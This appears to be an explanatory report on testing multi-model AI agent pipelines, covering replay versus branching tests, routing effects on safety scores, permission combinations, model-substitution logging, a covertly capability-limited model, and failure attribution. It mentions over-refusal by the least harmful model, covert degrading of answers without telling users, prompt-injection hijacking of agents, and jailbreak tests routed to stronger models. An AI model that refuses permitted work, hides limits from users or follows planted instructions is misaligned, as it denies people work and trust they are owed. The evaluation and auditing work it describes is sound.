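Live tests of agents are expensive, so evaluators often reuse logs. They record each model's output once, then score a router by looking up the outputs of the models it would have picked. This works for single questions because the choice of model doesn't change the question. But in an agent's task, each action affects what the model sees next.

In the date bug, suppose the log shows the cheap model searching the display code at step 12 and patching it at step 30. An evaluator wants to know what would have happened if the strong model had taken over at step 12. The strong model might have opened the storage code instead, and then the recorded steps 13 to 40 would not have happened. Inserting its answer into the old log would then produce a sequence of steps that no pipeline would run.

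Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, published in August, measured the size of this error with branching tests. The experiment used two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, on software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One model first attempted a repair alone. Gonuguntla then restarted the task from a point 30% or 70% of the way through. Each restart followed the same steps:

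1. Start a fresh copy of the software environment.
2. Run the recorded commands again up to the restart point.
3. Give the next model the same message history that the first model had.
4. Let the next model continue until the task ends.

The other model took over in the switched runs, while the same model continued in the control runs. The controls matter because a model may act differently on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. Gonuguntla also checked that the rebuilt environments were faithful, and 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same status code as before.

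Each cell in the table pools about 90 restarts. "Actions changed" is the edit distance between the two lists of commands (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other), divided by the length of the longer list.

| Switch | Restart point | Actions changed after a switch | Actions changed with the same model | Recorded steps still valid after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
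| Small to large | 30% | 94% | 67% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 75% | 49% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 90% | 23% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 61% | 16% | 39% |

Switching models changed 61–94% of the later actions. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed about three-quarters of the time. A replay evaluator would therefore have judged at least 92% of the later decisions in situations that didn't arise.

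In the control runs, the small model changed 67% of its own actions after an early restart, so switching to the large model added only 27 percentage points. The large model repeated its own actions much more closely, and in its runs the switch added 66 points. Both models ran at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token. Gonuguntla attributes the difference in repeatability to how the software ran the two models, which used different compressed number formats. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence about any step, even at temperature 0.

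Edit distance also exaggerates the practical difference, because it compares exact commands. Two models that read the same file with slightly different commands count as having acted differently.

The evidence about outcomes is much more limited. Gonuguntla tested a simple replay evaluator, which uses the second model's own recorded run on a task to predict the result of a switch on that task. It agreed with the live result 97–100% of the time, but only because almost every attempt failed. In five of its 356 predictions, either the predicted or the live result was a success, and it got all five wrong. It predicted failure for three repairs that succeeded after a switch, and success for two that failed. Predicting failure every time would have got two of the five right.

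Whether the task succeeded also changed in five switched runs, but in none of the 359 control runs. If switching had no effect, all five changes would occur in switched runs about 3% of the time. But the five came from only three tasks, and three independent changes would all occur in switched runs one time in eight.

The study's main limitation is that its models had solve rates of only 0–3%. They were small, ran on one graphics card and had at most 50 steps. A frontier model and a good cheap model might take different paths to the same correct repair, in which case replay would predict outcomes better than it did here. Gonuguntla acknowledges that the study shows that replay uses invalid situations, but not that it ranks routers wrongly. The use of invalid situations is still enough reason not to approve a pipeline on replayed logs alone.

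The old logs are hard to correct statistically for evaluating the new model. The standard correction gives more weight to recorded runs that the new model would have been likely to produce. If the new model were four-fifths as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a 50-step run would get a weight of 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, which would leave the evaluator with almost no usable data.

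A branching test also measures the strong model's influence directly. For the date bug, a deployer can restart the task just before the advisor call, run it many times both with and without the advice, and check whether the database holds the right dates. The restart repeats recorded commands without calling a model, so each run needs model calls only for the remaining steps.

The test should keep the pipeline's real limits in place. In one set of 30 tasks, Gonuguntla found that the large model used up its 50 steps without submitting a repair on 24 tasks, compared with 17 for the small model. This may be chance or a quirk of the setup, but escalating a task near the end of its step budget could plausibly make it less likely to finish.

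### When test requests take another route

An evaluator can run the complete, live pipeline and still test the wrong mixture of models. Take GPT-5's failure rates on non-violent crime, and suppose the evaluator's long, elaborate jailbreaks look difficult, so the router sends 90% of them to gpt-5-thinking. The measured failure rate would be

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6.6% = 1.1%.

If real users write short, casual requests and the router sends 90% of those to gpt-5-main, the failure rate in use would be 6.0%. The difference comes entirely from the routing. These shares are invented, but routers do respond to superficial features. For example, LiteLLM's classifier treated a three-word approval as a simple request.

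How testers access the product can also change which model handles their prompts. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that GPT-5.1 Auto was not available through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets programs call a model. Large automated tests usually run through an API, so testers had to choose Instant or Thinking themselves, bypassing the router. In ChatGPT, a tester who sends hundreds of prompts may reach the usage limit and end up testing a mini model that most users rarely see.

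Which model handles a request also depends on the user's plan and the date. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its Free and Go plans to a reasoning model. After that change, a November test of the free product would no longer have described what those users were getting. According to OpenAI, Free and Go users in late 2026 get GPT-5.6 Luna by default and cannot use GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester's subscription can therefore determine which model the test measures.

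By August 2026, paying users could also choose how much effort ChatGPT put into a response. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports safety scores at the lowest reasoning setting, which OpenAI considers representative of the vast majority of use, and capability scores at the highest. This is a sensible way to look for the weakest refusals and the greatest abilities, but neither set of scores measures the combination of safety and capability that a user gets at a middle setting.

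OpenAI also ran those safety tests without the product's other safeguards. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses broke policy, up from 3.3% for the previous model, but experiments in live use showed no increase. Both results may be correct, because the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. OpenAI planned to investigate the difference.

An evaluator can check for this problem by recording the route each test request takes and comparing the share on each route with the share in live traffic. If 20% of test requests escalate but only 2% of live ones do, the evaluator can reweight the results. Reweighting corrects the proportions, but the escalated test requests may still differ from real ones. The live shares may also shift when people use the product differently, even if the deployer changes nothing.

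### Comparing the router with a single model

A deployer may claim that a router makes the system safer than using one model for everything. To test this, the evaluator has to choose a single model to compare it with. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that this choice can reverse the result.

Some evaluators compare the router with whichever single model did best on the test data. This gives the single model an unfair advantage, because a deployer has to choose a model before seeing the requests, and the router must also decide without knowing the results. A fair comparison uses earlier data to choose both the router and the single model.

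Bhatti and Vaddina measured the advantage on HELM Safety, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. In their main test, they held out whole categories, so the router and the fairly chosen model were both tested on kinds of request that hadn't been used to select them. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. For the three smaller set sizes, this share is an average over many random sets of models.

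| Models to choose from | Best single model, chosen with hindsight | Router | Single model, chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router does worse than the model chosen in hindsight in every comparison, but on average it always does better than the model chosen in advance. The advantage of choosing in hindsight grows with the size of the pool. With 44 models in the pool, every held-out set had at least one model that produced no harm, but nobody could have known beforehand which one.

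The advantage depends heavily on whether the test requests resemble the earlier ones. Hindsight lowered harm by only 0.3–3.0 percentage points when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, but by 4.5–11.3 points when they held out whole categories. (The table comes from a separate run, in which the lowest figure was 4.3.) The second test is closer to a safety router's purpose, since a deployer most needs protection from requests nobody anticipated.

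The router's small advantage over the fairly chosen model mostly didn't come from routing. Its tuning could rely on the text of each request or on each model's overall record, and when the categories changed, it nearly always relied on the record. As a result, the router became another way of choosing one model. With pools of two models, it used more than one model within a test set in only 0.5% of cases, and with larger pools it never did. In the median comparison, it caused the same amount of harm as the model chosen in advance.

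The router did much better on familiar categories. With a random split, it beat on average even the single model chosen in hindsight, at every pool size. A deployer whose requests change little may therefore gain from routing, and should mention that its requests change little when reporting the result.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Bhatti and Vaddina examined seven safety datasets, and the effect met the statistical test they had set in advance on three. It was large only on the HELM data, where removing the copyright category cut the difference between the two kinds of split from 4.1 points to 1.1. The HELM result also depends on counting an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges flagged it. With one judge alone, the 11.3-point advantage for 44 models shrinks to 1.2.

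Better routing would have helped little with agents either. On AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, a perfect router that chose a model before each task would have reduced harm by at most two points, because one of the models was already close to perfect. The result doesn't cover pipelines whose models have different weaknesses, or those that switch models during a task. Bhatti and Vaddina say that measuring a mid-task switch would require branching tests.

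Using a single safe model has a drawback too. The least harmful model in the HELM pool refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A comparison that counts only harmful answers would favour a model that refuses too much, so the evaluator should also report completed work and wrongful refusals.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Even perfect tests of each component can miss a danger that exists only when the components are combined. Spera (2026) formalizes this argument in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

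Suppose one agent at the booking company can read customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send email but can't read the records. Neither agent can leak customer data alone, but the two can if the first passes records to the second.

In Spera's model, a rule adds a new capability when all the capabilities it requires are present. Starting from a set A, applying every available rule until nothing new appears gives the closure of A, written cl(A). A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Let r be reading the records, e sending email and f leaking the data, and let the only rule be that r and e together produce f. Then

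- cl({r}) = {r}, which is safe
- cl({e}) = {e}, which is safe
- cl({r, e}) = {r, e, f}, which is unsafe.

This proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe, so certifying the parts separately can't guarantee that the whole is safe. In the model, removing capabilities never creates a new one, so every part of a safe set is also safe.

The proof is short, and Spera says the mathematics isn't new, since security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents. In 900 recorded or annotated tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% had at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such combinations are common, but most are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't estimate how often safe components form a dangerous system. Spera has a provisional patent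 on the methods and therefore has an interest in their adoption.

The theorem relies on three strong assumptions: at least one forbidden capability requires two or more others together, a capability is never lost once gained, and the combined system can use everything its parts can do. The last may not hold in practice, because the agent that reads the records might have no way to pass them to the one that sends email, or a person might have to approve each message. The theorem also treats each capability as either present or absent, so it gives no probability of harm. It doesn't cover bad judgement either. In the date bug, the agent is allowed to edit both the display code and the storage code, and it does damage by choosing the wrong one.

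In practice, the theorem gives deployers a reason to review permissions across the whole pipeline. Once someone has written down the rules, a program can compute the closure quickly. Writing them down is harder, because people will leave out any dangerous combination they haven't thought of.

### A test procedure

For a pipeline like the booking website's, a deployer could proceed in this order:

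1. Record the version of every model, prompt, tool and router setting, and turn off automatic updates where the supplier allows it. A silent switch during the test could make the results meaningless.

2. List the outcomes that must never happen, such as a double refund or a leak of customer data. Check the permissions of all components together, and remove any that would allow those outcomes and that the pipeline doesn't need.

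3. Choose a single model to compare with the pipeline, using earlier results, and set aside some whole categories of task. Don't change the model after the test begins.

4. Collect a sample of real tasks and record the routes and state-changing actions. Group them by route and stakes, with a separate group for high-stakes actions that stayed with the cheap model.

5. Run tasks from every group through the complete pipeline in a sandbox, using the same entry point, monitors and limits as real users. Compare the share of tasks on each route with live traffic before looking at the harm rates.

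6. Continue until each group has enough results for the decision. About 300 tests without harm support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 support 0.1%. If real examples are too rare, write new ones and report them separately. Publish the rate for each group next to the weighted average.

7. Make the strong model fail on purpose. Block the advisor, exceed its rate limit and cut its answers short, then check whether the executor stops or carries on with an irreversible action.

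8. Run branching tests at the plan, the diagnosis, the final review and a few cheap steps, such as the first search. At each point, run the original model and a replacement about 20 times each. This will usually distinguish a 90% success rate from 50%, but not from 80%. Four restart points would take 160 runs.

9. Run the chosen single model on the same tasks, including the categories set aside. Compare harm, completed work, wrongful refusals and cost.

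10. Release the pipeline to a small share of users and check that the routes and harm rates match the test. After any change to a model, prompt, tool or router, repeat the steps it could affect, and add every failure from live use to the next test.

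## Knowing which model acted

To compare the routes in a test with those in live use, a deployer needs a log that identifies the model behind each step. Such a log can easily be wrong, because the harness may record only the name it put in the request. That name may refer to a product such as ChatGPT, which contains several models, or to an endpoint, the address where software sends its requests. The supplier, a gateway or the harness itself may then use a different model, or run the right model in a way that changes its answers.

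The model name in the response is better evidence, but it reveals only some of these changes.

| Cause | What happens | Does the model name in the response reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic routing | A router picks a model for the request | Yes, unless the response gives only the router's label |
| Usage limit | A smaller model takes over when the user's allowance runs out | Yes, with the same exception |
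| Safety fallback | A classifier flags the request and another model answers | Yes, if the supplier labels the switch |
| Outage | A gateway or harness retries the request on another model | Yes |
| Routing fault | The right model runs on a wrongly configured server | No |
| Update in place | The supplier changes the model but keeps its name | Only if the name includes a version |
| Change at run time | The supplier alters the prompt or the model's internal state for some requests | No |

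A supplier won't necessarily substitute another model during an outage. Anthropic's API, for example, returns an error if the requested model is overloaded or over its rate limit, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*. If a different Claude model answers, the most likely reason is a retry rule in the deployer's own gateway or harness. A model can also become unavailable for other reasons. Fable 5 became unavailable on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, following a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind. A pipeline with a retry rule could have continued with another model.

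Updating a model can change its answers as much as switching to a different one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of responses without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. If a log recorded only "GPT-5 Instant", a reviewer couldn't tell from it which version had acted. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API in February 2026 without changing its name.

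The software around the model matters too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes in March and April, one of which concerned reasoning effort. The model's weights (its learned parameters) had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that the API was unaffected. A log with only the model's name would not have shown the product changes.

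### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Classifiers screened requests to Fable 5. If they flagged a request on a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, the Claude apps passed it to the older Opus 4.8 and told the user. Fable 5 itself answered requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them, but Anthropic limited the quality of those answers and didn't tell the user.

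Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the 319-page safety report for the two models. The company has since replaced the paragraph, but Willison (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* both quoted it. It gave three examples of how the safeguard could work:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
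- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of specially trained weights

The first version of Anthropic's safeguard weakened Fable 5's answers without switching models. The original paragraph in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". The revised report describes that version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and says that Anthropic replaced it with forwarding to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* is therefore wrong that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose this. Fine-tuning comes closest to a switch because it adds weights, but Anthropic listed it only as one possible method. A log would have correctly named Fable 5 but would not have shown that Anthropic had weakened the answer.

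Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card on June 11. Flagged requests about frontier AI would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

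Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust against users' probing. Someone who sees every refusal can keep rewording a request until it passes. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and block less legitimate work. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic may restrict this kind of work but criticizes the secrecy as a serious mistake.

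Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for 0.1% of traffic and all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower the share, but even at ten times the average volume the share would still be 3%.

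Some of those organisations also evaluate models or use them for research. A team that tested Fable 5 on training code could have reported too low a score, and a team that used it to build an experiment might have blamed a failure on its own idea. Evaluators can account for a visible fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Score | Trials that fell back to Opus 4.8 |
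|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | None |
| Fable 5 | 84.3% | 20.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | Not applicable |

If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the trials without a fallback, the whole 3.7-point gap came from the 20.9% of trials with one. Those trials would then have scored about 18 points lower than they would have with Mythos 5 (3.7 / 0.209), which is much more than the overall gap of 5.3 points between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The flagged tasks may be ones where those two models differ most, or the handoff in the middle of a task may itself lower scores. The estimate is rough because results vary between runs, and it requires a record of the fallbacks.

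Visible fallbacks also affect safety scores. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 when Anthropic tested it with its safeguards on, but requests fell back to Opus in over half of the transcripts. The result therefore measures the two models and their classifiers together.

Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard looks weaker in hindsight. By September 2026 the safeguard was visible, yet Anthropic said frontier AI development was among the categories with few false positives. Hiding it may mainly have allowed Anthropic to launch earlier.

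### How fallbacks work now

The Claude apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response shows which model answered. The conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Which model takes over depends on the original model and the topic, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explain.

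| Flagged request | From Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. If switching is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

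The API doesn't switch models by default. It returns a response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as `cyber`, `bio` or `frontier_llm`. The request counts as successful, so a harness that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. The developer can set `fallbacks` to "default", which retries the request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category, if there is one, or to a list of up to three models to try in order. A deployer that has tested a particular fallback model should name it, because Anthropic's recommendations can change. In the apps, for example, flagged requests about frontier AI went to Opus 4.8 in June and now go to Opus 5.

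When another model answers, the `model` field in the response names it, and `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. A marker in the content also shows where one model took over from the other. Even so, a careless log can be wrong:

- In a streamed response, which arrives piece by piece, the first piece names the requested model. If the refusal comes partway through, a log written at the start will name the wrong one.
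- For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. These responses have no handoff marker, so the log has to use `usage.iterations`.
- After a refusal partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model receives the text written so far but not the first model's reasoning or tool calls. If the response isn't streamed, it doesn't receive the partial answer at all.

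A fallback can also fail if its model is overloaded. The API then returns the original refusal, so requests that the fallback would normally answer can be refused during busy periods.

Even a few fallbacks matter in a mixed pipeline, because the strongest models, which handle the decisive steps, tend to have the strictest classifiers. If a 200-call task sends three calls to Fable 5 and one falls back, that is only 0.5% of all calls but a third of those meant for the frontier model.

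### Earlier cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a 1-million-token context window. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

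Even 0.8% matters for an agent that makes many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance of at least one such call in a forty-call task would be

1 − 0.992⁴⁰ = 0.27,

or 27%. In practice a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so the fault probably affected fewer tasks but damaged each of them more.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and two other bugs were causing different symptoms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. Checking the model's name wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4.

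On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* describes a September 27 investigation that used telemetry, the technical data an app exchanges with its servers, to show that ChatGPT was sending messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder reports that even harmless emotional or personal messages triggered the switch, and that ChatGPT didn't notify users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router that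 worked message by message, and said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users could not turn the switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

OpenAI had announced the principle, but users couldn't easily see when it applied. The model that received sensitive messages also kept changing. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant in early October. When OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users in December, it ended this safeguard too, according to Storyboard18. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Instant had improved enough to handle these conversations itself. Anyone investigating a ChatGPT answer from that autumn would need to know the message's date and how it was routed, because the model shown in the menu might not be the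 one that answered.

### Checking from outside

The simplest check is to read the model field in the raw response. In February 2026, a Codex user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on logging, and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in that field (*Ask HN*, 2026). The likely cause was a safeguard, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, that rerouted requests from accounts with suspected cybersecurity risks. At one point, only a test version of Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request. According to the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, API customers would receive an explicit error instead.

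This check depends on the supplier labelling the response truthfully. It would also have missed the Sonnet 4 fault and Fable 5's hidden safeguard, since the name was correct in both cases. Asking the model what it is gives weaker evidence, because the model may repeat a name from its instructions or its training data.

Outsiders can also test the model's behaviour. They run a fixed set of questions once as a baseline and again later, then look for a drop in accuracy. Suppose the expected model answers 90% correctly and a substitute answers 70%. With baseline accuracy p₁ and later accuracy p₂, the number of questions in each run has to be about

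n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table applies this to a complete switch and to the two rates in Anthropic's routing fault.

| Share of requests switched | Accuracy in the later run | Questions needed in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% | About 60 |
| 16% | 86.8% | About 1,600 |
| 0.8% | 89.8% | About 560,000 |

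A fixed question set is good at detecting that a model has been completely replaced, but nearly useless when another model is substituted only rarely. It also can't distinguish a different model from an update to the original or a faulty server.

Auditors can learn more from each answer by comparing its wording, or the probabilities the model gave to each token, with the output of a trusted copy of the model. This is practical for open-weight models, which auditors can run themselves. For a closed model such as Fable 5, the only reference answers come from the supplier being tested, so auditors can detect a change but can't easily prove which model is running.

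A change that targets particular topics is even harder to detect. General questions would probably never have triggered Fable 5's hidden safeguard, so an auditor would have had to ask about frontier AI development. The auditor would not have known how well the unmodified model could answer, so a poor answer might have been due to a hidden restriction or just a difficult question.

### What to record for each step

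A deployer can catch the switches that suppliers report without solving this audit problem, but the harness has to save the details from each response. Suppose the date-bug pipeline sends its transcript directly to Fable 5 for advice, with `fallbacks` set to "default". Before the first consultation, the executor opens an old security report that contains attack code. A classifier flags the transcript, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Twenty minutes later, the second consultation goes straight to Opus 4.8.

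| Field | What to record | First consultation | Second consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The name requested and the name returned, with the versions of the prompt and harness and the reasoning effort | Requested Fable 5, received Opus 4.8 | Requested Fable 5, received Opus 4.8 |
| Route reason | The rule, score, refusal category or error that determined the model | Refusal, category `cyber` | Earlier fallback still in force |
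| Fallback flag | Whether a model other than the intended one answered | Yes | Yes |
| Context passed | The exact input that the answering model received | Transcript up to step 10, including the security report | Transcript up to step 30 |
| Output | The full answer, any tool calls, the stop reason and any partial answer | Advice to check the storage code | Approval of the repair |

The pipeline's settings list Fable 5 as the advisor, but the model gave no advice in this task. A log based only on handoff markers would have included the first switch but not the second.

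Each entry also needs a time and the supplier's request ID, so that the supplier can find the same call in its own records. The entry should include failed attempts as well as the one that produced the answer. If the supplier doesn't return a value, the harness should write "unknown", because copying the requested name would create a false record. If advice arrives encrypted, the harness should store the encrypted block and mark the output as unreadable.

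## Tracing a bad outcome to a step

Failure attribution is the task of finding the step that caused a failure and the model that took it. A log that names the model behind every step doesn't show which step was at fault. Attribution is also harder than ordinary debugging. The overview *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails, while an agent can fail silently, and the consequences of an early decision can appear many steps later.

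### Three candidates for blame

Suppose the booking website's date bug returns a week after the repair. In this pipeline a frontier model writes the plan, a cheap executor does the work, and a small model writes to customers. An investigator reads the trace and finds three mistakes.

| Step | Model | Mistake | Would correcting it have kept wrong dates out of the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frontier planner | Names the wrong software release as the origin of the bug | No, because no later step used this detail |
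| 12 | Cheap executor | Searches only the display code and decides to make the repair there | Yes |
| 40 | Small messaging model | Tells customers that their dates are now correct | No, because the wrong repair was already in place |

The message to customers is the last visible error and the one they will complain about. The plan contains the earliest unrepaired error, but the decisive step is the search at step 12. A deployer who starts from the complaint might replace the messaging model, and one who reads from the top and stops at the first mistake might pay for a better planner, but neither change would fix the bug.

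The answer also depends on which outcome the investigator wants to explain. If the question is why customers were falsely reassured, the message is decisive too, and so is the search. When more than one error is decisive, benchmarks usually pick the earliest. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) counts an error as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to change.

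Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, which instead looks for the first unrecoverable step. The executor could have recovered from its poor search at any point before it submitted the patch, so AgentRx might name the submission rather than the search. Before comparing two tools, a deployer should check that both are designed to find the same kind of step.

### How often automated methods find the step

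The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing (summarized in Arslan, 2026, *Audit Without Verification*).

High agent accuracy is easier to achieve than high step accuracy because an agent usually takes many steps, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. It is especially easy in a pipeline where one cheap model, the executor, does nearly everything. If the executor causes 80% of the failures, a program that always names the executor is right 80% of the time without examining any failure.

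BLADE, from October 2026, examines how each step used the information it received. It works in three stages:

1. For every step, a model called Jev estimates which earlier steps it depended on, repeated, contradicted or repaired.
2. Jev checks up to two of the most likely sources for each step. It judges whether the receiving agent used the source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it.
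3. Jev reads the whole trace together with these findings and picks the decisive step. It can pick any step, including one without a finding.

In one of the paper's examples, a program correctly computes that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. A method that only traced where the answer came from might attribute the mistake to the program.

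Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs and compared it with simply showing Jev the whole trace.

| Source of the failed runs | Kind of failure | Right step, whole trace only | Right step, BLADE | Right agent, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% | 58.6% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 78.7% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
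| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five | | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.8% |

Methods have clearly improved since 2025. Most of the improvement probably comes from better models, because the simple method also does far better than 14.2%. BLADE still misses the decisive step more than two-thirds of the time on the hand-built system.

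Performance also falls as runs get longer. On Magentic-One, BLADE found the responsible step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps, but in 56.1% of those with more than seven. The date bug example, at forty steps, would fall in the longer group.

High scores on injected failures warrant some caution. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, which its makers created by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. This makes the location of the error reliably known, but the insertion can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026) report in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that in one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step containing reasoning, regardless of what it said, was therefore 99.7% accurate.

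Small models trained on those labels scored almost perfectly. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy dropped by 31–99 percentage points, while untrained judges lost at most 9 points. Guo and colleagues tested other systems and removed the fields that revealed the inserted error, but Xu and Gao found that the error's position is a strong clue in most of the benchmark's systems. A deployer should therefore test an attribution tool on natural failures from its own pipeline.

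BLADE is cheap enough to use as a first pass, at an estimated $1.90 for all 1,228 runs. A reviewer can use its findings to decide where to read first. On the natural failures, 11.9% of the decisions that BLADE flagged for introducing an error were the decisive step, compared with 5.2% of decisions without a flag.

### Failures with more than one cause

All these scores assume a single culprit. *Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) instead gives each participant a degree of responsibility. Every agent signs its messages and cites the messages it acted on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Audita then discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, grades the rest, and reruns the task with each proposed cause changed to confirm that the change makes the outcome less likely.

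The grade is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where X is a smallest set of actions that would have had to change together to prevent the outcome, and W is the set of other actions that must stay as they were for the change to work. If correcting one action would have been enough, ρ is 1. Suppose instead that two agents each order the deletion of the old booking records, and either order would have been enough. Both would have to change, so each gets ½. Grades needn't add up to 1, and they aren't findings of legal fault.

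The example shows a weakness in branching tests that replace one step at a time. The records would still be deleted if only one of the two deletion orders were replaced, so testing each order separately would suggest that neither mattered.

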